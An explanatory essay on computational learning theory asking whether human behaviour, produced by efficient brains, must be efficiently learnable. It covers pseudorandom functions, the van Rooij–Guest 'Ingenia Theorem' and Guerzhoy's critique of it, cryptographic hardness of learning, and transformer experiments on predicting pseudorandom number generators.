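# Whether data produced by efficient physical processes like brains must be efficiently learnable

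## The question and the terms it needs

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which patterns an algorithm can learn from examples, and what resources this takes. Human behaviour comes from brains, which have a finite number of cells, a small energy supply and little time in which to act. The field raises the question of whether these limits imply that an algorithm with limits of its own could learn to predict or imitate people, given enough records of what they do in which situations. Cryptography gives a reason to doubt this, because cryptographers build fast and simple processes whose output nobody can predict without a secret.

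### From physical brains to learnable behaviour

Computer scientists call a process *efficient* if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on a problem of size n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. This cutoff is crude, but it separates very different rates of growth. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

A *sampler* is a process that uses random bits, and possibly some stored information, to produce data. Card-dealing programs and weather simulators are samplers. One can also treat a person or a population as a sampler that takes in situations and produces responses. The *behaviour distribution* gives the probability that people meet a given situation and respond in a given way. A *learner* is an algorithm that receives examples from a sampler and outputs a predictor or an imitator.

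In these terms the intuition becomes an argument:

1. A brain is a physical system of bounded size, and any stretch of behaviour takes a bounded time.
2. An efficient sampler can reproduce the output of any physical process of bounded size and duration.
3. So the behaviour distribution belongs to a tractable class, the class of distributions that efficient samplers produce.
4. An efficient learner can learn any distribution in that class from examples.
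5. So an efficient learner can learn human behaviour.

Hardly anyone contests the first premise. The second needs some support from physics, but people on both sides of the debate about learning have granted it. The dispute is about step 4, which is easy to miss because "tractable" can describe both producing the data and learning from it. A sampler produces its output from its internal state, whereas a learner has only the output and must find something that can serve in place of that state.

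In the philosophy of science, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that, even if everything is physical, "complexity barriers" could under certain conditions put the reduction of one level of description to a lower one out of reach. Explanation is a different task from learning from examples, but in both cases the fact that something is physical doesn't establish that it is accessible to an investigator with bounded resources.

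### Hidden state and the two costs of learning

A sampler's *hidden state* is information inside it that shapes its output but that the learner never receives. The key inside an encryption device is one example. A person's memories are another, for anyone who has only a record of what the person did.

Hidden state can increase both the number of examples a learner needs, called the *sample complexity*, and the amount of computation it needs to make use of them, called the *computational complexity*. The computational complexity can be enormous even when the sample complexity is modest. Suppose that some program of K bits predicts a person's yes-or-no answers perfectly. Fewer than 2^(K+1) programs are that short. A program that errs on more than a fraction ε of situations agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so once m is somewhat above 0.7 × K/ε, it is very likely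 that every program with an error rate above ε has failed on at least one example. For a program of a million bits and an error rate of one per cent, that means about seventy million examples, which is not many by the standards of machine learning. Those examples would be enough to identify a good predictor, but the obvious way to find it is to try every program in turn, which could take around 2^1,000,000 trials.

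Cryptography depends on problems for which there seems to be no method much better than trying everything. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Given f(x) for a random x, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. ("Negligible" means that the chance eventually falls below 1/n^d for every constant d as the input size n grows.) The standard candidate is multiplication of two large random primes, since recovering the primes from their product appears to be very hard for ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

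If one-way functions exist, so do two other tools. A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. A *pseudorandom function* is an efficient function with a secret key, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, even after they have seen its outputs on many inputs of their choice. Cryptographers know how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, and a pseudorandom function from any pseudorandom generator.

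A device that uses such a key to answer questions is an efficient sampler, and the key is a hidden state of modest length. But no efficient learner can predict the device's next answer noticeably better than by guessing, because a successful predictor could be used to distinguish the answers from random ones. So if one-way functions exist, step 4 is false as a general statement.

A learner may produce a different kind of distribution from the one that generated its data. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, distinguishes sampleable distributions from computable ones, for which an algorithm can calculate the probability of a given output. According to Fortnow, training data often come from sampleable or more complex distributions, whereas a machine learning model yields an efficiently computable one. Sampling strings from a pseudorandom generator, for example, takes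 very little computation, but an efficient algorithm for computing their probabilities would break the generator. It could distinguish the generator's outputs from truly random strings, because the generator never outputs nearly all of the latter, so they have probability zero.

Theorists ask the question about families of samplers indexed by a size n, because it is trivial for one fixed, finite brain. Some finite program produces data with the same distribution as that brain, and an algorithm that ignores its examples and prints that program would count as a fast learner. The terms "polynomial" and "negligible" also have no meaning for an object of a single size, since they describe how a quantity such as running time or a probability changes as n grows.

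### A theorem about learning to be human-like

The dispute took its present form in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that no feasible procedure can learn human-like behaviour from data. They grant that a computational process generates behaviour, and they allow that every human cognitive process may run in polynomial time. Their position is therefore compatible with the first three steps of the argument above, but they reject its conclusion.

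They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data are free of error and bias, and she may use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has the following form. She receives a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, and b is a behaviour, written as a string of fixed length. For each situation there is a set B(s) of behaviours that a human might show, within the larger set B of all possible behaviours. She must find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the luck of the sampling,

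Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B(s)|/|B| is the chance that a blind guess is right. If humans might do any of five things in a situation, out of a hundred possible things, guessing succeeds five per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia has to beat that by ε(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be very small, but they must be non-negligible, which means at least 1/n^d for some constant d once n is large. Van Rooij and colleagues chose this weak requirement on purpose. They reason that if even this is infeasible, building a system that is really like a human must be harder still.

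The proof is a reduction showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. Perfect-vs-Chance involves a distribution over pairs of an n-bit string x and a single bit y, a size limit k, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a tiny margin, 1/2^(n^(1−δ)) for a constant δ between 0 and 1. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, despite the wide gap between the two cases, this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions an algorithm can check quickly.

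If a fast learning method M solved AI-by-Learning, we could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. We treat the strings x as situations and the bits y as behaviours, set K = k, and run M on samples from the unknown distribution. We then test the resulting program on fresh samples. We repeat this a polynomial number of times and keep the program with the best score. If it does clearly better than chance, we answer that a perfect predictor exists, and otherwise that none does. With enough repetitions, the answer is right with high probability. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is hard, no such M can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

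They conclude from it that any system engineers build in the near future will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks, and that the same goes for models of single capacities such as language or reasoning. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't support all of this. The hardness result depends on the widely held but unproved assumption that fast algorithms, even randomised ones, cannot solve every problem in NP. It also concerns only how the required computation grows as n increases. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, makes the general point that complexity results mostly describe the limiting behaviour of fully general solutions to problems with a size parameter. The Ingenia Theorem gives no value of n at which the computation becomes infeasible, and a forecast about the next few decades needs such a value.

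Van Rooij and colleagues list the number of samples among the resources that must become astronomical, but their reduction gives no reason to think so. It makes the computation hard, but a moderate number of examples is still enough to single out a good predictor. This follows from the counting argument given earlier, because a short program predicts single bits perfectly in the case where Dr Ingenia is supposed to succeed.

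### An arbitrary distribution in place of the human one

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy raised the more serious objection, first in the preprint *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) and then, in 2026, in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original article. He points out that D stands for two different distributions. In the informal set-up, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the reduction, D is whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any distribution that an efficient sampler produces. A method that worked well on human data might fail on those other distributions. Nobody could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

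The proof does work if M has to succeed on every efficiently sampleable distribution, and the appendix to the original article requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution". But the theorem then rules out only a universal learner. As Guerzhoy notes, it was already well known that there are efficient functions that no efficient learner can learn.

Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, and no step of the mathematics changes. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet pictures is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would apply just as well to this task, which is plainly learnable for images of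 any size. A defender could object to the first example, but not the second, that ImageNet has one fixed size and so success there does not contradict a claim about how difficulty grows with size.

The argument wrongly moves from the worst case to a particular case. Guerzhoy compares it to reasoning about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. SAT is NP-complete, so presumably no fast algorithm handles every formula, but it doesn't follow that a given formula is hard. For instance, a fast algorithm exists for formulas whose clauses each have only two terms. The same error undermines van Rooij and colleagues' claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data and a low standard for success make Dr Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every efficient sampler may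 make it much harder, and the proof doesn't show which effect is larger.

Saying that efficient sampleability is already a serious restriction, and that human behaviour is close to arbitrary within it, does not answer the objection to the theorem. Many efficient samplers produce strings that no human would ever produce, while real behaviour has a great deal of structure. The moves of human chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy reports that the article and its first author both imply that the restriction matters. This is the closest the exchange comes to an answer, and van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply.

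Structure of this kind is enough to meet the threshold in AI-by-Learning, though it does not make behaviour predictable in any fuller sense. If a chess player chose among the legal moves with a pseudorandom function, no efficient learner could predict the next move much better than by guessing among them. But in a position with thirty legal moves, a program that plays any one of them would match the player about one time in thirty, whereas a blind guess among all 4,096 pairs of squares would match one time in 4,096. Human behaviour surely contains regularities at least as easy to learn as the rules of chess. If so, the theorem's very low threshold, which was meant to strengthen the result, makes it implausible as a statement about people.

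Guerzhoy does not rule out repairing the proof, but a repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks are believed to learn quickly from natural images because their architecture suits such images. Some architecture might suit human behaviour equally well, and no one has proved otherwise. Another approach would be to find a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable on its own, perhaps carrying out algorithms, and argue that this part is of real interest.

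The original authors still stand by the result. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest published an article warning psychologists against treating AI systems as minds. Radboud University's news item about the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying, with a reference to their earlier research, that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, repeated that the proof instead establishes that some efficiently sampleable functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions.

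The failure of the proof does not support the original intuition. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable. Read as a result about universal learners, the theorem counts against step 4 of the intuitive argument, the claim that efficient learners can learn everything efficient samplers produce. Van Rooij and colleagues start from the failure of that generalisation and conclude that human behaviour is among the exceptions, while the intuitive argument assumes there are none. Neither gives a reason for classing the human sampler as learnable or unlearnable. The efficiency of brains is not enough, because a device running a pseudorandom function is efficient too. The reason would have to come from something more specific about people: how their brains compute, how they came to have such brains, or what they actually do.

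## How an efficient process can produce unpredictable data

In 1950 Alan Turing questioned the assumption that observing a simple machine for long enough will always reveal how it behaves. He had written a program for a computer in Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing wrote that he would "defy anyone" to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to an untried number. *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) uses the passage as an epigraph. Turing gave no proof, but in the 1980s cryptographers proved such a claim for a particular kind of program, assuming that one-way functions exist.

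### A tree of pseudorandom values

A truly random function on k-bit strings is a table with 2^k rows, each filled in by k coin flips. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1983; journal version 1986), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali point out that writing down such a table takes k × 2^k bits, which is about 4 × 10^40 for k = 128. An efficient device can store only a short key. Their construction uses the key to compute any single entry on demand, and no efficient test can tell the resulting table from a random one.

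The construction uses a pseudorandom generator G that turns an n-bit seed into 2n bits. Let G₀(s) be the left half of its output on seed s, and G₁(s) the right half. The key s is the root of a binary tree, and a node with value v has two children, G₀(v) on the left and G₁(v) on the right. The bits of an input give a path down from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the output is the value at the end of the path.

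With three-bit inputs the tree has eight end points. To compute the output for 010, the device does the following:

1. It applies G to s and keeps the left half, G₀(s).
2. It applies G to G₀(s) and keeps the right half, G₁(G₀(s)).
3. It applies G once more and keeps the left half, so that F_s(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s))).

The input 011 follows the same path until the last step, where it takes the other half of the same output of G. The device never stores the tree, which has 2^128 end points for 128-bit inputs. It applies G 128 times for each input.

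Comparing four versions of the three-bit device shows why its outputs look random. Version 0 is the real device. In version 1, coin flips supply the two values just below the root, and G computes everything further down. In version 2, coin flips supply the four values on the next level, and in version 3 they supply all eight outputs, which makes it a truly random function. Suppose no efficient test can distinguish an output of G from a random string with an advantage above ε. Versions 0 and 1 differ in one application of G to a random seed, versions 1 and 2 in two, and versions 2 and 3 in four. That is seven applications in all, so no efficient test can distinguish the real device from a random function with an advantage above 7ε.

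This count would grow exponentially with input length, but a test that makes q queries reaches at most q nodes on any level, so the bound becomes roughly k × q × ε, a loss of security that is only polynomial in k and q. With 128-bit inputs and a billion queries, k × q is about 2^37. If the generator has ε = 2^−80, such a test can distinguish the resulting function from a random one with an advantage of at most about 2^−43.

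Goldreich and colleagues assumed a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output, but later work removed this restriction. Bogdanov and Rosen note the converse, that pseudorandom functions exist only if one-way functions do.

### Why no efficient learner can predict the outputs

To make the device into a source of examples, keep only the first bit of each output. A situation is now a random k-bit string x and the response is a single bit, F_s(x). Suppose that some efficient learner, after seeing q examples, outputs a predictor that gives the right response to a new situation with probability 1/2 + γ. We can use it to examine a sealed box that contains either F_s, for a random key s, or a truly random function R:

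1. Query the box on q random inputs and pass the results to the learner.
2. Draw one more random input x* and note what the learner's predictor gives for it.
3. Query the box on x*. If the prediction is right, declare that the box contains the keyed function, and otherwise that it contains R.

If the box contains F_s, the prediction is right with probability 1/2 + γ. If it contains R, the value at x* is a coin flip independent of the examples, so the prediction is right half the time. The exception is when x* repeats an earlier input, which happens with probability at most q/2^k. The procedure therefore distinguishes the two cases with advantage at least γ − q/2^k, and it takes little more time than the learner does. Since F_s is pseudorandom, that advantage must be negligible, and so must γ. A learner with even 51 per cent accuracy would give an advantage of about 0.01, which is enough to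 break the function.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the learner works, as long as both the learner and the predictor it outputs run efficiently.

Data can also be unpredictable to learners that choose their own questions. Goldreich and colleagues describe a "Query-and-Learn" test, in which an algorithm queries a function on inputs of its choice and then picks a new input to be tested on. It receives either the function's value at that input or a random string, and must decide which. They proved that no efficient algorithm can do meaningfully better than guessing on a collection of functions if and only if the collection passes all efficient statistical tests.

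The claim would be false for a single fixed key, as it would be for a single fixed brain. The proof rules out any efficient learner that does noticeably better than chance on average over randomly drawn keys.

### What a 128-bit key costs the learner

There are 2^128 possible keys of 128 bits. A wrong key agrees with any given one-bit answer about half the time, so after m answers the expected number of wrong keys that still fit is about 2^(128−m). At m = 128 that is about one. At m = 150 it is 2^−22, or one in four million, so 150 answers almost certainly leave only the right key. (This treats the functions belonging to different keys as unrelated, which is what one would expect of a well-designed family.)

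But finding the key by trying keys one after another takes 2^127 trials on average, half the number of possible keys. The table gives the figures for other key lengths, with the same margin of 22 extra answers and a hypothetical machine that tries a billion billion keys per second.

| Key length in bits | One-bit answers needed | Average number of trials | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 520,000 | far less than a second |
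| 64 | 86 | 9 × 10^18 | nine seconds |
| 128 | 150 | 1.7 × 10^38 | five trillion years |
| 256 | 278 | 5.8 × 10^76 | 2 × 10^51 years |

Each extra bit in the key means the learner needs one more answer and has twice as many keys to search. A short description therefore reduces the number of answers the learner needs but not the computation, unless it is so short that the learner can try every possibility, as with the 20-bit key.

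Exhaustive search is the obvious method, but it may not be the fastest. If one-way functions exist, though, devices can be built whose output no efficient method can predict. If one-way functions don't exist, efficient learners can learn data of this kind on average.

### Formulas, automata and shallow circuits

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994, first presented in 1989), Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that are hard to learn. Their search matters here because a quick human reaction may be simple enough to learn even if more elaborate devices are not. They treated an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes the method of encrypting, so an eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages and collect pairs of ciphertext and message. These pairs are examples of the decryption function.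 The function has a short program, which the recipient uses, but the encryption would be worthless if an eavesdropper could learn the function from examples.

In the RSA system, a number N and an exponent e are public, and N is the product of two secret primes. The sender encrypts a message x as y = x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. The recipient knows a secret exponent d and recovers x by computing y^d mod N. In the learning problem that Kearns and Valiant built from RSA, a situation consists of N, e and the list y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all mod N. The response is the last bit of x, which shows whether x is odd or even.

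Anyone who has d can compute the response with a shallow circuit, because the list already contains the results of the slow, step-by-step part of the work and only multiplication remains. If d were 13, which is 8 + 4 + 1, one would multiply y⁸, y⁴ and y from the list and read off the last bit. By a 1988 theorem, anyone who could predict the response even slightly better than chance without d could also recover whole messages.

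Kearns and Valiant extended the result to three simple classes of function. Boolean formulas combine true-or-false inputs with "and", "or" and "not". Finite automata read a string once, from left to right, and store only their current state, which is one of a limited number. Threshold circuits of constant depth have a fixed number of layers, however long the input. An efficient learner for any of these classes would break RSA and solve two other old problems in number theory, one of them a form of factoring. This holds even if the learner barely beats chance, and whatever form its predictor takes. The hardness is also more telling than in the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, which concerns worst cases, because it arises for keys drawn at random and the examples are easy to produce.

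Whether automata can be learned efficiently depends on how the learner gets its data. Dana Angluin had found an efficient method for learners that can ask about strings of their choice as well as see random examples. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov showed under similar assumptions that the other two classes, formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits, remain unpredictable even to a learner that can choose which inputs to ask about.

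The threshold circuits matter most for the question about brains. A threshold gate adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set level, which is roughly the textbook model of a neuron. Theorists commonly idealise fast neural processing as a threshold circuit with few layers, because neurons are slow and a quick response leaves time for only a few to fire in sequence. Kearns and Valiant describe these circuits as a simplified form of neural network.

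But their hard examples are rather contrived, because every situation has to contain a list of powers. A function by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold does not require such a list. Its key consists of numbers a₀, a₁, …, a_k, and its public parameters are a prime q and an element g of a group with q elements. For an input x₁…x_k, the function multiplies a₀ by each a_i for which x_i = 1, takes the remainder mod q, and raises g to that power.

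In a toy example with g = 2, the powers of g mod 23 take eleven values, so q = 11. The key is 3, 5, 7, 4. For the input 101, the product is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, which is 5 mod 11, so the output is 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 mod 23. For the input 111, the product is 3 × 5 × 7 × 4 = 420, which is 2 mod 11, so the output is 2² = 4. In practice the numbers would have hundreds of digits.

This is the tree construction with a generator chosen for its algebraic structure. At level i, an input bit of 0 leaves the current value unchanged, and a 1 raises it to the power a_i. An ordinary tree needs k successive steps, but here the exponents multiply, so one product and one exponentiation are enough. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can carry out both operations.

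The outputs are pseudorandom if no efficient algorithm given g^a and g^b can tell g^(ab) from a random element of the group. Naor and Reingold's *Number theoretic constructions of efficient pseudo random functions* also gives a function that is pseudorandom if factoring is hard. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so these results apply only to learners that run on ordinary computers. Bogdanov and Rosen describe other shallow constructions based on noisy linear equations, which the quantum factoring method does not help solve.

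A device may not be learnable even if it has a limited number of layers and its gates resemble neurons. However, these circuits need precisely set weights, and the results leave open whether a brain could have such weights or whether there would be any reason for it to.

### Data that are hard to imitate

An imitator, unlike a predictor, has to produce new data with the right distribution. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguished learning a *generator*, which turns random bits into new samples, from learning an *evaluator*, which calculates the probability of any given sample. They found a class of distributions, made by feeding random bits into a single layer of "or" gates, for which computing the probabilities is intractable even for someone who has the circuit. Yet when each gate has only a few inputs, an efficient algorithm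 can reconstruct the whole circuit from samples, so a learner can imitate the distribution even though no efficient evaluator exists.

Other simple samplers do produce data that is hard to learn from. Suppose a machine prints a row of random bits and then one more bit, which records whether the number of ones at certain secret positions was odd. One time in ten, at random, it prints the wrong final bit. The machine has to remember only its place in the row and one other bit. With an evaluator, one could predict the final bit as well as the noise allows by comparing the probabilities of the two possible endings. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret positions from such noisy data. Kearns and colleagues showed that, if there is none, learning an evaluator is intractable for probabilistic finite automata, a class that includes this machine.

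When the learner only has to produce a generator, they could prove hardness only for a much more powerful class, the samplers that polynomial-size circuits can implement. An example is a sampler that prints pairs (x, F_s(x)), now with the full n-bit output. To test whether a sealed box contains the keyed function F_s or a truly random function, one can train the imitator on pairs from the box, have it produce a new pair (x′, y′), and query the box on x′. If the box contains F_s and the imitation is good, y′ will nearly always match the box's answer. If the function is truly random, the learner has no information about its value at a new input, so y′ will match about once in 2^n attempts. A good imitator would therefore break the pseudorandom function. "Good" here means close in statistical distance or KL divergence, two strict measures of how far apart distributions are. A judge without the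 key could not tell the sampler's pairs from ones with random bits in place of F_s(x).

*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) shows that if an efficient learner could imitate every sampler that small circuits can implement, then another could predict the labels given by any small circuit, as long as the inputs come from an efficient sampler. Xiao considers the restriction to efficient samplers reasonable on the ground that efficient computation can account for all physical phenomena, which is also the second step of the intuitive argument about brains.

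For a particular sampler, though, imitation can be much easier than prediction, as with the RSA data of Kearns and Valiant. Every situation includes N and e, so an imitator can pick its own x, encrypt it, and attach the last bit of x. The resulting pairs have exactly the right distribution, but this doesn't help it find the bit for a ciphertext someone else chose. People mostly respond to situations they did not choose, so imitating a person in the ordinary sense is closer to prediction.

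### Sequences that only look random

Data can look irregular and still be learnable. *Linear congruential generators*, which are widely used in scientific computing, produce each number from the last by the rule x_(t+1) = (a × x_t + c) mod m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a start at 0, the sequence runs 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and then repeats. It visits every number below 16 in an order that looks jumbled, but even and odd numbers alternate, the remainders mod 4 repeat every four steps, and the second half is the first half with 8 added or subtracted. In binary, the lowest bit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, and so on.

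Someone who knows m can do even better with a little algebra, working out a and c from three successive terms. The first two differences here are 3 and −1, so a must satisfy 3a = −1 mod 16, which gives a = 5, and then c = 3. The same calculation works however large m is, provided m is a power of two and the sequence has full length. Yet generators of this type with 88 bits of state pass BigCrush, a demanding battery of statistical tests. Passing a fixed list of tests is a much weaker property than cryptographic pseudorandomness.

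In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, would find such structure from examples alone. They trained networks to predict the next number in a sequence, then tested them on sequences with values of a and c that had not occurred in training, so the networks had to work out the rule from the earlier numbers in the test sequence. For moduli from 2^16 to 2^32, they drew training sequences from 1,024 multipliers and 1,024 increments. A two-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy even at m = 2^32, about four billion.

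The number of terms the network needed as input before it could predict the sequence grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus m. A six-layer network trained on about four million sequences reached 60 per cent accuracy on moduli up to 2^16 that were absent from its training data.

Tao and colleagues examined a small network trained with m = 2,048 and found out how it predicted the next number. Its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on in the sequence. At each position, the network looked back 2^k steps, the largest power of two available, and copied the lowest k bits of the number there. This worked because those bits repeat every 2^k steps, which is the weakness visible in the sixteen-number example. Other parts of the network then computed the higher bits.

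*Permuted congruential generators* are designed to hide this weakness. They update an internal state with the same linear rule, but shift, combine and rotate its bits by an amount that depends on the state, and output only part of the result. They pass BigCrush with about 49 bits of state. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained networks on several variants, with m between 2^14 and 2^22. At m = 2^16, networks trained on a single variant predicted almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs, and one network trained on all the variants exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after 512.

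The largest experiment, at m = 2^22, used a network with 52 million parameters and about four million sequences of 1,280 numbers each, or 5.4 billion numbers in all. The network exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after seeing about 1,000 outputs. When Tao and Barkeshli revealed only the top bit of each 16-bit state of a simpler linear generator, a network still predicted the next bit with 95 per cent accuracy after seeing 256 bits.

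The networks in these experiments are far from threatening cryptographic generators. The number of outputs they needed grew as half the square root of m, so it doubled with every two bits added to the state. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, is a permuted congruential generator with a 128-bit state. If the same trend held, a network would need 2^63 outputs from it, or about nine billion billion.

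That generator isn't secure, though. Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack from 2020 that recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, if the multiplier and scrambling rule are known. The attack exploits algebraic structure that remains after scrambling. Cryptographic generators are designed so that exploiting any remaining structure would require solving a problem believed to be intractable. Tao and Barkeshli leave transformers' performance on such generators to future work.

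*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that transformers with suitable weights can run a linear congruential generator and the more complicated Mersenne Twister. Training may still fail to find those weights. At m = 2^20, networks that started from random weights were still at 4 per cent accuracy when their training budget of 75,000 steps ran out. Networks that started from a model already trained on a smaller modulus learned the task within the same budget, although the sequences were equally learnable in both cases. Similarly, a model's failure to predict some part of human behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is unlearnable, because a different course of training might succeed.

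## When all efficiently produced data would be learnable

If one-way functions exist, efficient learners cannot learn everything that efficient samplers produce, so step 4 of the intuitive argument about brains is false. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient learner can learn any efficiently produced source on average, and step 4 is true in that sense. "On average" means that the learner succeeds with high probability when an efficient random process has set the sampler's hidden state, as when a program generates a random key. The learner may still fail on rare states.

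Impagliazzo and Levin announced this equivalence in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990), a paper mainly about a different problem, writing that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". They left the details of the proofs for a later version, and other computer scientists worked them out over the next 33 years. Anyone who concludes that human behaviour is learnable merely because brains are efficient is therefore assuming that one-way functions don't exist, which would make nearly all modern cryptography breakable.

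### Running a sampler backwards

One can treat a sampler as a function of its seed, the string of random bits it uses, including those that set its hidden state. Suppose a learner knows the sampler's program and wants to predict the rest of its output from the first part. If the learner can find a seed that produces the same first part, it can run the program on that seed to get a continuation.

The learner needs to pick at random from all the seeds that fit the data so far. Suppose that 1,000 seeds fit, and that 750 of them make the next bit a 1. A seed picked at random gives a 1 three times in four, which is the right probability. An ordinary method of inverting functions only has to find some input that fits, so it may always find the same seed and always predict the same bit. But in 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved that if efficient algorithms can invert every efficient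 function, they can also pick nearly at random among the inputs that fit.

In *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993), Blum, Furst and colleagues worked on the other direction of the equivalence, turning hard learning problems into cryptographic tools. Learning theory usually requires a learner to succeed on every function in a class, so a problem can count as hard even if some learner fails only on a few functions, or only when the input length is odd. Such a problem would be useless for cryptography. So Blum and colleagues used a model in which one efficient process draws the function and another draws the inputs. A problem is hard in this model if no efficient learner can predict the function's value on a new input noticeably better than chance, on average over these draws.

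They built a pseudorandom generator from any such problem. It uses part of a random seed to draw a function f and treats the rest as a list of inputs x₁, …, x_m. It outputs the inputs followed by the values f(x₁), …, f(x_m). If a 128-bit key determines the function and there are 150 inputs of 128 bits each, the generator turns 19,328 random bits into 19,350 bits of output.

Suppose an efficient test could tell this output from random bits. If the function values were replaced with coin flips, one at a time, until the whole string was random, the test's results would have to change noticeably at some position. A learner could put the input it wants to predict at that position, run the test once with 0 as its value and once with 1, and choose the value that made the string look more like the generator's output. It would predict better than chance, which contradicts the assumption that the problem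 is hard. So every learning problem of this kind gives a pseudorandom generator, and hence a one-way function. If one-way functions don't exist, neither do such problems.

Blum and colleagues also showed that a learning problem gives a one-way function even if learners can beat chance on it, as long as they cannot get their error rate close to zero. But their model fits people poorly because it assumes that the function never changes and is drawn independently of the inputs. People change over time, and their habits help determine which situations they face.

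### Alice, Bob and Eve

In 2006 Naor and Rothblum, in *Learning to Impersonate*, removed the first restriction. In their model Alice and Bob share a secret, which Alice uses to recognise Bob. Eve watches Bob's messages and wants to produce a next message that Alice would accept as his. The process runs as follows:

1. A program G uses random bits to produce an initial public state p₀ and an initial secret state s₀. Alice and Bob know both, and Eve sees only p₀.
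2. In each round, Bob runs a program D on the current public state, the current secret state and some fresh random bits. It produces a new public state and a new secret state.
3. Eve sees the new public state. She either watches another round or stops.
4. When she stops, she outputs a distribution for the next public state.

The public state is the record of Bob's messages so far. The secret state can be any size and can contain anything Bob remembers. This makes the model much more general than the hidden Markov models that engineers use for speech recognition, whose hidden state is small and depends only on the previous one. Eve knows the programs G and D, but she never sees a secret state or Bob's random bits.

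Naor and Rothblum compare Eve with Alice, who knows the initial secret s₀ and the public record but none of Bob's later secret states. Eve succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distribution she predicts is within statistical distance ε of the one Alice would predict. Comparing Eve with someone who knew every secret state would be unreasonable, because Bob might flip a hundred coins in one round, store the results and announce them in the next. Nobody without access to his current state could predict that announcement.

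In the human case, Alice would be someone who knew everything about a person's brain when the record began and has seen only their public behaviour since. If a random process in the brain leads the person to decide privately on Tuesday what to say on Wednesday, Alice can't foresee what they will say, so Eve isn't required to foresee it either.

If Eve has unlimited computing power, she can always learn to do as well as Alice. After each message, she uses the public record to work out how probable each possible initial secret is. If nearly all the probability lies on secrets that imply almost the same distribution for the next message, Eve can pick one of those secrets and use the distribution it implies. If the likely secrets imply different distributions, she can't yet predict the next message, but she will learn something about the secret when the message arrives.

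Suppose the secret is two random bits. Bob sends a fixed greeting in the first round, the first bit in the second, and the second bit in the third. Eve can predict the greeting but not the next two messages. Each of those messages reveals one bit, so after the third round she knows as much as Alice.

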